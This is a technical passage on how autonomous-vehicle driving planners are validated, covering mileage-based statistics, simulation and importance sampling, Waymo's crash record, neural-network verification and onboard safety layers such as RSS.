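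*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses this reasoning to compare automated cars with human drivers. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would need to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound is then $4.74/n$.

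Those 275 million miles would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring its fatality rate to within 20% would require data from about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the well-known mileage estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also makes little difference with 96 deaths, though it would matter with two or three.

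Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, establishing the same bound takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### Using evidence from before the road test

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to try to reduce the required mileage by taking into account what engineers already know about the car. This method starts from the beliefs an assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else.

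Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate $h$. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly $0.1h$ and a 10% chance that it is just above $h$. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than a human is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.1hn}}{0.9\,e^{-0.1hn}+0.1\,e^{-hn}}$$

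The method reaches 95% confidence after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the evidence justifies only 50% confidence at the start, it takes 300 million miles, so the method saves no miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that the starting confidence could come from verifying parts of the car's learned algorithms or its safety subsystems. That is hard for a neural planner, because engineers can't determine its behaviour by inspecting its weights.

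The road data also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The paper shows that records which don't distinguish these two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

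Records of safety drivers taking over are similarly limited because, once the driver brakes, nobody can observe whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the result then depends on the simulator.

### What old miles prove about a retrained planner

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the same software version drove them.

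Retraining can change a neural planner's behaviour in any situation, including ones the new training didn't cover. Suppose a retrained policy makes a different choice only once in every million decisions. At ten decisions a second and 25 mph, that is once every 700 miles, or about 400,000 times in 275 million miles. If one in 100,000 of those choices causes a death, the new version adds four deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause about three. A check on a few thousand recorded scenes would almost certainly miss the change.

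Imitation-trained planners have the same problem, since they also store everything they have learned in one set of shared weights. Reinforcement learning probably makes it somewhat worse, because the policy's actions create the situations it trains on, so a small change to the reward can alter both those situations and what the policy learns from them. *World Engine* penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one, which limits the average change but not the change in a particular rare situation.

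Hand-written planners have a limited advantage in reusing old miles after a software change. If engineers change the rule for level crossings, they can find every part of the code that uses it and argue that miles without a level crossing still count. But if they change one of PDM-Closed's scoring weights, any decision could change, and the old miles then provide about as little evidence as they would for a neural network. A new perception system can weaken the evidence from old miles for any planner.

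Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence afterward. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats the failure rates before and after an update as two related unknowns. If an assessor can justify believing that updates rarely make the car worse, they can then carry over part of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also fitted trends to 51 months of takeovers by safety drivers in Waymo's cars, a period that included many software updates. But reliability doesn't necessarily improve steadily, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out, so each version still needs some road testing.

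A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and updates its planner every eight weeks drives 40 million miles with each version. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the fatality rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, which is about seven times the human rate. Human drivers would have about 31 reported injuries over the same distance, so 40 million miles is plenty to compare each version's injury rate with theirs. The company needs other evidence about deaths.

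### Making rare dangers common in simulation

A simulator can make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road and then correct for this. The method is called importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the natural probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. $C(x)$ is 1 if the planner crashes and 0 otherwise. After $N$ simulated drives, the estimated crash probability is

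$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans on one drive in 10,000, and the planner hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The crash probability is then one in a million per drive. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%.

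Now let the pedestrian step out on half of the simulated drives. This is 5,000 times too often, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. In 20,000 drives, about 10,000 pedestrians step out and the planner hits about 100 of them:

$$\hat p=\frac{100\times0.0002}{20{,}000}=10^{-6}$$

The answer and its precision are the same, with a 5,000th of the driving.

The method has two main weaknesses. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many drives they simulate. The test can also miss crashes that the engineers didn't think to make more common. Suppose the planner also crashes once in a million drives because it misjudges a merging lorry. The 10,000 drives without a pedestrian have only about a 1% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate would almost always be near one in a million, when the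 true figure is two in a million.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers can also let an algorithm look for the planner's weaknesses. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, a learning algorithm controls the things that could go wrong, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)-K\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no crash}]$$

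Here $p(x_t)$ is the natural probability of the disturbance at step $t$, and $K$ is a large penalty for ending the test without a crash. The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the algorithm searches for the most likely way to make the planner fail. A crash that takes one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score higher than a crash that takes three independent events with a probability of 1 in 100 each.

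*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) describes a search for likely failures of a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

The search produces a list of likely failures for engineers to fix. It doesn't give a crash rate, because a planner with one likely failure may be safer than one with a thousand slightly less likely ones. Finding no failures doesn't prove the planner is safe either, since the search may have missed them.

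### Dense reinforcement learning for test traffic

Importance sampling becomes difficult in real traffic, where many vehicles make many decisions. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all the altered decisions. If a test makes each of 100 decisions 10% more or less likely, the weights can differ from 1 by a factor of almost 14,000. A few drives with huge weights may then determine the estimate.

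Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by training the test traffic to intervene only when it matters. Their method, published in *Nature*, works roughly as follows:

1. Models fitted to recorded human driving give the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles.
2. The vehicles follow these models for most of the drive. When a crash is possible, a neural network can raise the probability of a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the tested car.
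3. The program records how much it changed the probability and weights the outcome accordingly.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that the estimated crash rate becomes as precise as possible.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because most moments in traffic can't lead to a crash and only add noise to training. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. Gigaflow's advantage filter is similar, but it selects steps by how surprising their outcome was.

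The researchers tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated vehicles. By training the simulated traffic, they could evaluate the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. At those ratios, a test that needs 275 million miles in natural traffic would need between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

Using reinforcement learning this way is safer than using it to drive the car. If the network learns badly, the estimate becomes less precise, but the weights still keep it correct on average, provided that every natural manoeuvre remains possible. The method also works for any kind of planner, although traffic that quickly exposes one planner's weaknesses may take much longer to expose another's.

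The same research group later focused on the traffic models, because any error in the natural probabilities causes an error in the estimated crash rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated traffic trained to reproduce real rates of crashes and near misses as well as ordinary driving. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source simulator that searches for dangerous situations its designers didn't specify.

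### Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy drove an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident. This is stricter than human crash statistics in one respect, because even the lightest touch counted, but running a red light without hitting anything did not.

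The other drivers were cautious copies of the same policy, and the researchers also made the test easier than training in several ways:

| Setting | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving style | random, from cautious to reckless | cautious for everyone |
| Time between decisions | 0.3 s | 0.066 s |
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Length of road users | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Traffic lights | random timing, some missing | CARLA's normal system |
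| Random errors in vehicle movement | yes | no |

The policy also received vehicle dimensions enlarged by 10 cm on every side, which gave it an extra safety margin. Every road user was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the test included nobody the size of a pedestrian or an ordinary cyclist.

The researchers wanted to show that the simulator can run dense traffic for a long time without accidents, and these choices make sense for that purpose. They cite human crash rates "for reference", but human drivers also have to deal with pedestrians, bad weather, worn tyres and people who drive differently from them.

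The same policy's other results show how much the test environment matters. It had an avoidable collision about once every 20 hours in Waymax's difficult scenes, but only one incident of any kind every 153,000 hours in its own simulator, a rate almost 8,000 times lower.

At its training speed, Gigaflow simulates 3 million km of driving in under half an hour, so researchers could measure the average crash rate in simulation very precisely. More simulated driving wouldn't reduce the remaining uncertainty, which comes from differences between the simulator and the road.

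### How engineers check a simulator

Engineers can test some parts of a simulator directly. They can brake a real car on a wet track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one, or run the perception software on real and rendered images of the same street. They can also compare speeds, gaps and near misses in simulated traffic with those in recordings of real traffic.

But accurate parts don't guarantee accurate crash rates, so engineers also have to test the whole simulator against something they can measure. They might use it to predict how often the fleet will brake hard on next month's routes, then compare the prediction with what happens. If the simulator predicts 400 cases and the fleet has 410, the simulator probably models ordinary conflicts well. This is still weak evidence about deaths, which often have different causes from hard braking, such as a drunk driver on the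 wrong side of the road.

A planner's score in the simulator can't replace such checks. REAP's parking policies did almost equally well in the three simulators they were trained in, but the one trained in CARLA never managed to park the real car.

Simulations of real crashes are more directly tied to what happens on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about mistakes that humans make, but the test doesn't cover crashes that only an automated car would cause, because it starts from situations in which a human crashed. Waymo has also built a virtual human driver called ReD, which it likens to a behavioural crash dummy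 (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

### Training and testing in the same simulator

If a simulator lets a car brake slightly harder than the real one can, a policy trained in it by reinforcement learning may follow other vehicles too closely. A test in the same simulator would rate this as good driving, because the braking error would still be there.

Imitation-trained and hand-written planners don't learn from the simulator in this way, but their developers still use simulated scores to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 equally safe versions on scenes where each crashes ten times on average. The best will typically crash only about five times, by luck. If the team publishes that figure, its planner will look twice as safe as it is.

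New test scenes remove this second problem. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes the AlpaSim challenge, which tests planners on thousands of hidden scenes from ten countries. Each team gets the same fixed number of official attempts, so it can't keep adjusting its planner to the test. The planner must also fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

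Even with hidden test scenes, a policy could learn to exploit a flaw in AlpaSim's rendering or traffic that is present in every scene, because teams can download the simulator and train in it. Testing in a second, independently built simulator would be better. The policy trained in Gigaflow was tested this way on three benchmarks. Even that can miss errors that both simulators share, such as traffic that never breaks the law.

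### Waymo's Critic

Companies also need an automated way to judge driving, because there is too much of it for people to watch. Waymo uses its automated Critic to review millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated ones. The Critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving and for smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving system risks being the judge of its own performance.

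A separate Critic reduces that risk only if it makes different mistakes from the system it evaluates. If the training data for both lacked a certain kind of scooter, the car may drive too close to one and the Critic may not flag the error.

Engineers could estimate how much the Critic misses by having people independently review a sample of the same driving. Suppose the Critic finds 90 serious faults, the reviewers find 50, and 45 are on both lists. The Critic caught 45 of the reviewers' 50, or 90%, so its 90 faults suggest a total of about 100. If people and the Critic tend to miss the same faults, the real total is higher. Waymo's description of the Critic doesn't give a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust a clean report from it.

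### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest body of road evidence on a driving system with learned parts. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
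|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Because three is so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48%, probably because a car can do little to stop others from hitting it from behind.

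The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

Waymo analyses its own record, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% below the rate for human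 drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often. The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo compares itself there with 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. In Phoenix, both benchmarks are 1.33 without the correction. The San Francisco benchmarks probably differ because Teoh and colleagues include the whole surrounding urban area, such as Oakland, while Waymo concentrates on the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but with the other benchmark its 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 47%.

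Empty taxis also make the injury figures look better. In the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% of the Waymos had nobody inside. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Empty taxis can't explain the whole improvement, because airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Beating the average driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Limiting the comparison to recent models removes the effect of old cars, but the human drivers still include bad ones.

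The record covers a narrow range of conditions too. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The published comparison leaves out motorways and includes almost no driving in snow. The cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software.

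Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, mentions reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses and driving into floodwater. A car that passes stopped school buses a thousand times without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash count, but a good Critic should report every case.

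The 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they don't complete the test. They span nearly six years of software versions, although the newer versions drove most of them. The test also requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The company says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

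## Formal verification and safety checks in the vehicle

Road tests and simulation measure how often a planner fails, but they can't rule out failures in untested situations. A mathematical proof can rule out failures in every situation within a defined range. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural planners, so many engineers leave the planner unverified and add a separate program that checks each plan before the car follows it.

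### Bounding what a network can output

An engineer might want to prove that the network never commands acceleration when the car ahead is 15 to 20 metres away and both cars are travelling at 45 to 50 km/h. Testing can't prove this because those ranges contain infinitely many possible inputs. A verification tool instead uses the network's weights to calculate bounds on its output for all of those inputs. If no output within the bounds would accelerate the car, the property holds.

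The difficulty is that the calculated range is usually too wide. Take a tiny network with one input $x$, which lies between 2 and 4:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-h_2$$

The simplest method tracks only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Here $h_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $h_2$ between 1 and 3, so the method bounds the output between −1 and 3. The output is actually always 1. The bounds are too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same $x$. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

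Better tools bound each neuron by straight-line functions of the input, which gives exactly 1 in this example. They still lose precision at any neuron whose input could be either negative or positive. If that input ranges from −1 to 3, the tightest straight line above $\max(0,x)$ is $\tfrac34(x+1)$. At $x=0$ the neuron outputs 0, but the upper bound is 0.75. The tool can remove this error by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, but 50 such neurons can require up to $2^{50}$ cases, or about a million billion.

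In practice, a good tool can rule out most cases early. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled almost as many. But verification software can itself be wrong. One of the better tools gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

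The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 46 times as many as Gigaflow's policy. But the problems for that network, like the competition's traffic-sign problems, only tested whether small changes to an image's pixels could change the label the network gives it. A proof that a network still recognises a stop sign after such changes is useful, but it doesn't show that the car will stop at the sign.

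### Steering through fog that nobody rendered

The range of inputs to a camera-based planner is hard to define because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that letting each pixel vary separately would require a range so wide that the resulting bounds would be meaningless. They instead describe how the objects in the image can move, but have tested this only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole.

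Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, apply a similar idea to driving. They take two images from the same position in CARLA, one clear and one with fog, darkness or low sun, and blend them:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{cond}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The tool then has to bound the steering over one number, $s$, instead of thousands of separate pixels. The researchers did this for four networks with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons. No larger driving network appears to have published bounds of this kind. On one of the two roads, the calculation covered 133 positions and took minutes on one GPU.

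They also worked out how much steering error the car could tolerate. The simulated car had 67 cm of free space on each side of its lane and drove at 32 km/h. A steering error of more than 0.84° would use up this space if it lasted just under 1.9 seconds. For one policy, the worst case lay between the clear image and the full disturbance, so checking only those two images would have missed it.

Only the bound on each image's steering output is proven. The conclusion about staying in the lane also depends on how long a steering error lasts, which the researchers estimated from simulated drives on one of the roads. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also look different from light fog. The networks were trained by imitation and controlled only the steering, at constant speed. The method would work the same way for a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because it uses only the trained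 weights.

Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks are harder to verify. With the same number of neurons, their bounds were 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks. A team that plans to verify its policy therefore has a reason to choose a wide, shallow network.

### Following the car over time

A safe output at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe drive, so the proof also has to include the vehicle's motion. If $f$ is the vehicle model, $o$ the sensor model and $\pi$ the policy, the next state is

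$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\ \pi(o(x_t))\big)$$

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds the policy's actions over that set, and uses the vehicle model to calculate a new set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets includes a collision, the car is safe for the period they cover.

Each new set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If every step made the set 5% too wide, then at ten decisions a second it would be about 11 times as wide as it should be after 5 seconds, and about 130 times after 10 seconds.

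*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on closed-loop problems of this type. In one problem, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that travels at about 108 km/h behind another car. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and slows down. All four tools proved that the distance stays safe for five seconds, each in less than four seconds of computing.

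This proof is closed-loop, but it covers an easy case with one other car, no steering, and initial speeds that vary by only 0.2 metres per second. The network imitates a model predictive controller, so it isn't reinforcement learning. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons.

Verification can fail over longer periods. A spacecraft-docking controller trained with reinforcement learning appeared safe in simulations, but none of the tools could prove that it stays within its speed limit for 40 seconds across the original range of starting speeds. In one tool, the calculated set grew until it was useless. Another succeeded only after the researchers halved that range.

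Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces grows quickly. One tool divided the starting range for a drone into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Halving the range of each of the roughly thousand numbers in a Gigaflow observation would produce $2^{1000}$ pieces, more than any computer could check.

How a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues also include two networks that steer a small robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a version that used whole sets of possible states instead of single ones. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) goes further and trains a policy directly on the calculated sets,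 without a reward. Neither method has yet been shown to work for a planner in traffic.

### A proof for trips of any length

Engineers can avoid the growing sets by defining a set of states from which the car can still brake in time, then proving that certain actions keep the car inside that set until the next decision. A car that starts in the set and takes only those actions never leaves it, however long the trip.

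*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves this for motorway driving in a single lane, with another car ahead or behind. The proof allows the car's reaction time and braking power to vary within limits. To verify a neural network, a tool then only has to check whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state in the safe set.

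The researchers applied this to two networks trained with reinforcement learning and found many such states, partly because the simulator didn't match the written specification, so a network could learn actions there that the specification forbids. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this as a general problem, since verifying a reinforcement-learned system requires a correct and useful model of its environment.

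Even if a car's network fails the test, engineers can use the same proof to protect the car. Once they have a formula for the permitted actions, the car can check each action the network chooses against it while driving. Each check takes one simple calculation instead of an analysis of the whole network.

### Four ways to correct an unsafe plan

**Action masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.2. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets that probability to zero, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that masks unsafe lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. Masking suits policies with a short list of actions, such as Gigaflow's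 12. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found masking only in systems with such policies.

**Projection** works for continuous actions. It replaces the policy's action $u_\pi$ with the closest safe one:

$$u=\arg\min_{u'\in U_{\text{safe}}}\ \lVert u'-u_\pi\rVert^2$$

If the policy wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² but anything above −0.5 is unsafe, the car slows down at 0.5 m/s².

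**Control barrier functions** are a common way to define the safe set for projection. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit, and require

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

The safety margin may then shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. For car following, $h$ could be the gap minus 2 metres and minus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Suppose the car travels at 14 m/s behind one at 12 m/s, with $\alpha=0.5$ per second. At a gap of 30 metres, the car may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 26 metres it has to slow down by at least 0.33 m/s², and at 23 metres by at least 1.33 m/s². The car therefore brakes early and gently, but the rule works only if the car can brake as hard as the rule requires. If the car 26 metres ahead were stationary, the required braking would be more than 8 m/s², which is impossible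 on most wet roads.

**Replacement** discards the plan altogether. Before accepting a new plan, the program checks that the car could still stop safely after following the plan's first moments. If it couldn't, the car follows the stopping manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. This needs no knowledge of how the planner works, but the correction can be abrupt. For networks that output probabilities, Prebet and colleagues describe the gentler option of taking the most probable action that passes the check.

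### How much distance is safe?

All four methods need a definition of "safe". The best-known one for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its minimum distance to the car ahead is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

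Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when the front one brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car responds after half a second, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.2 metres before it responds and 27.7 metres while braking. The front car stops in 12.1 metres, so the minimum distance is

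$$7.2+27.7-12.1\approx 22.8\text{ metres}$$

The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. 9 metres is enough if engineers can rely on the rear car to brake at 8 m/s² too, but the rear car needs 34 metres if it takes a second to respond.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users. It does not guarantee that the car will never crash. If another driver cuts in 5 metres ahead, the car has to respond properly, but a collision may still happen, in which case the other driver is responsible under the rules.

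### Collisions and progress with a safety layer

The clearest recent measurements come from robots, not cars. *CarryOn* (2026) tests a layer that checks a robot arm's movements for collisions, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) does the same among moving obstacles. The policies in both are large models that turn images and instructions into actions.

| Study | Measure | Without layer | With layer |
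|---|---|---|---|
| *CarryOn* | attempts with a safety violation | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| *CarryOn* | task completed without a violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | attempts with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In *CarryOn*, the layer prevented most violations, but the robot completed hardly any more tasks safely. The share of attempts that ended with neither a violation nor a completed task rose from about 22% to 68%. In traffic, this would be a car that crashes much less but often fails to reach its destination. In the other study, most of the prevented collisions became successes. A layer can therefore make a policy safer without making it more useful, and whether it does both probably depends on how well the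 policy can continue after a correction.

How well a safety layer works can also depend on the direction the danger comes from. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a safety layer for mobile robots that move among people. The layer reduced collisions with people directly ahead by at least 82% for both policies tested. The robot could have avoided these collisions by stopping. When people crossed the robot's path from the side or behind, the reduction was 76% for one policy and only 35% for the other.

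*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a safety layer with a standard emergency brake in simulated valet parking among pedestrians. In the paper's example, the layer brakes earlier and more gently. This advantage is plausible because an emergency brake activates only when a crash is close, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many crashes the layer would prevent.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

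A safety check during training prevents many pointless crashes, so the policy spends more time on useful driving. Aradi's survey describes a motorway agent that learned faster and more reliably with such a check. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* reports that action masking consistently speeds up learning.

A drawback of the safety layer is that the policy may come to depend on it. If a mask always blocks acceleration near other cars, the policy never experiences the consequences of accelerating there, so it doesn't learn to avoid it. It then drives well only as long as the layer works. Designers can reduce this problem by subtracting some reward whenever the layer intervenes, but they must then choose the size of the penalty. If it is too large, the policy will stay far away from situations where the layer might act.

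Adding the layer only in the vehicle causes a different problem, because the policy was trained without its corrections. Suppose the policy proposes a lane change to pass a parked lorry and the layer rejects it. A tenth of a second later the scene is almost the same, so the policy proposes the lane change again, and the car may stay behind the lorry indefinitely. Corrections can also put the car in situations the policy never encountered in training.

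The safest approach is probably to train the policy with the safety layer, penalise it whenever the layer intervenes, and then test it both with and without the layer. The test without the layer shows how much the car's safety depends on that single program.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless taxis use a layer of this kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. It also states that Waymo trains its driving system with reinforcement learning in simulation, a point the company's August 2026 article leaves open. The 2025 article doesn't specify how much of the system's ability comes from this training and how much from recorded driving.

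In the August 2026 article, Waymo says the layer is independent and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The company considers this arrangement non-negotiable for driverless cars at scale, because it is hard to understand how a single network turns pixels into steering commands.

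But the layer is itself "AI-based", and Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it differs from the short, provable formula of Prebet and colleagues. Learned components may help it judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross, which no simple formula can do, but they also bring back some of the uncertainty that a separate check is supposed to remove.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the planner. According to the 2025 article, the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the planner and the layer rely on the same perception, both may miss the same cyclist.

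Shared errors like this can matter more than the quality of the check. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan every 10,000 km and the layer misses 1% of them. A dangerous plan then gets through every million km. If 5% of the dangerous plans result from perception errors that affect both the planner and the layer, the layer misses almost 6% of all dangerous plans, and one gets through every 168,000 km. If the layer caught all the dangerous plans that didn't result from shared errors, one would still get through every 200,000 km.

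### What a guarantee leaves out

Every guarantee in this field has conditions. In the RSS example, the car needs a gap of 22.8 metres if the vehicle ahead is travelling at 50 km/h. If perception overestimates that speed and the vehicle is actually travelling at 40 km/h, the car needs 27.2 metres, so a 22.8-metre gap is 4.4 metres too short. If perception misses the vehicle altogether, the car cannot apply the formula to it.

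Assumptions about other road users can also fail. If the vehicle ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the safe following distance is about 35 metres. Engineers could design the car to always allow for such a stop, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it.

Strict rules can also make ordinary driving impossible. In the dense merging traffic that Bouton and colleagues studied, some gaps were under 2 metres. A car that strictly followed the RSS formula with the same settings could never enter such a gap, because even at 7 km/h it would have to stay 2.1 metres behind the car ahead. With the same response time and braking, a car passing parked vans can drive at only about 26 km/h if it has to be able to stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead.

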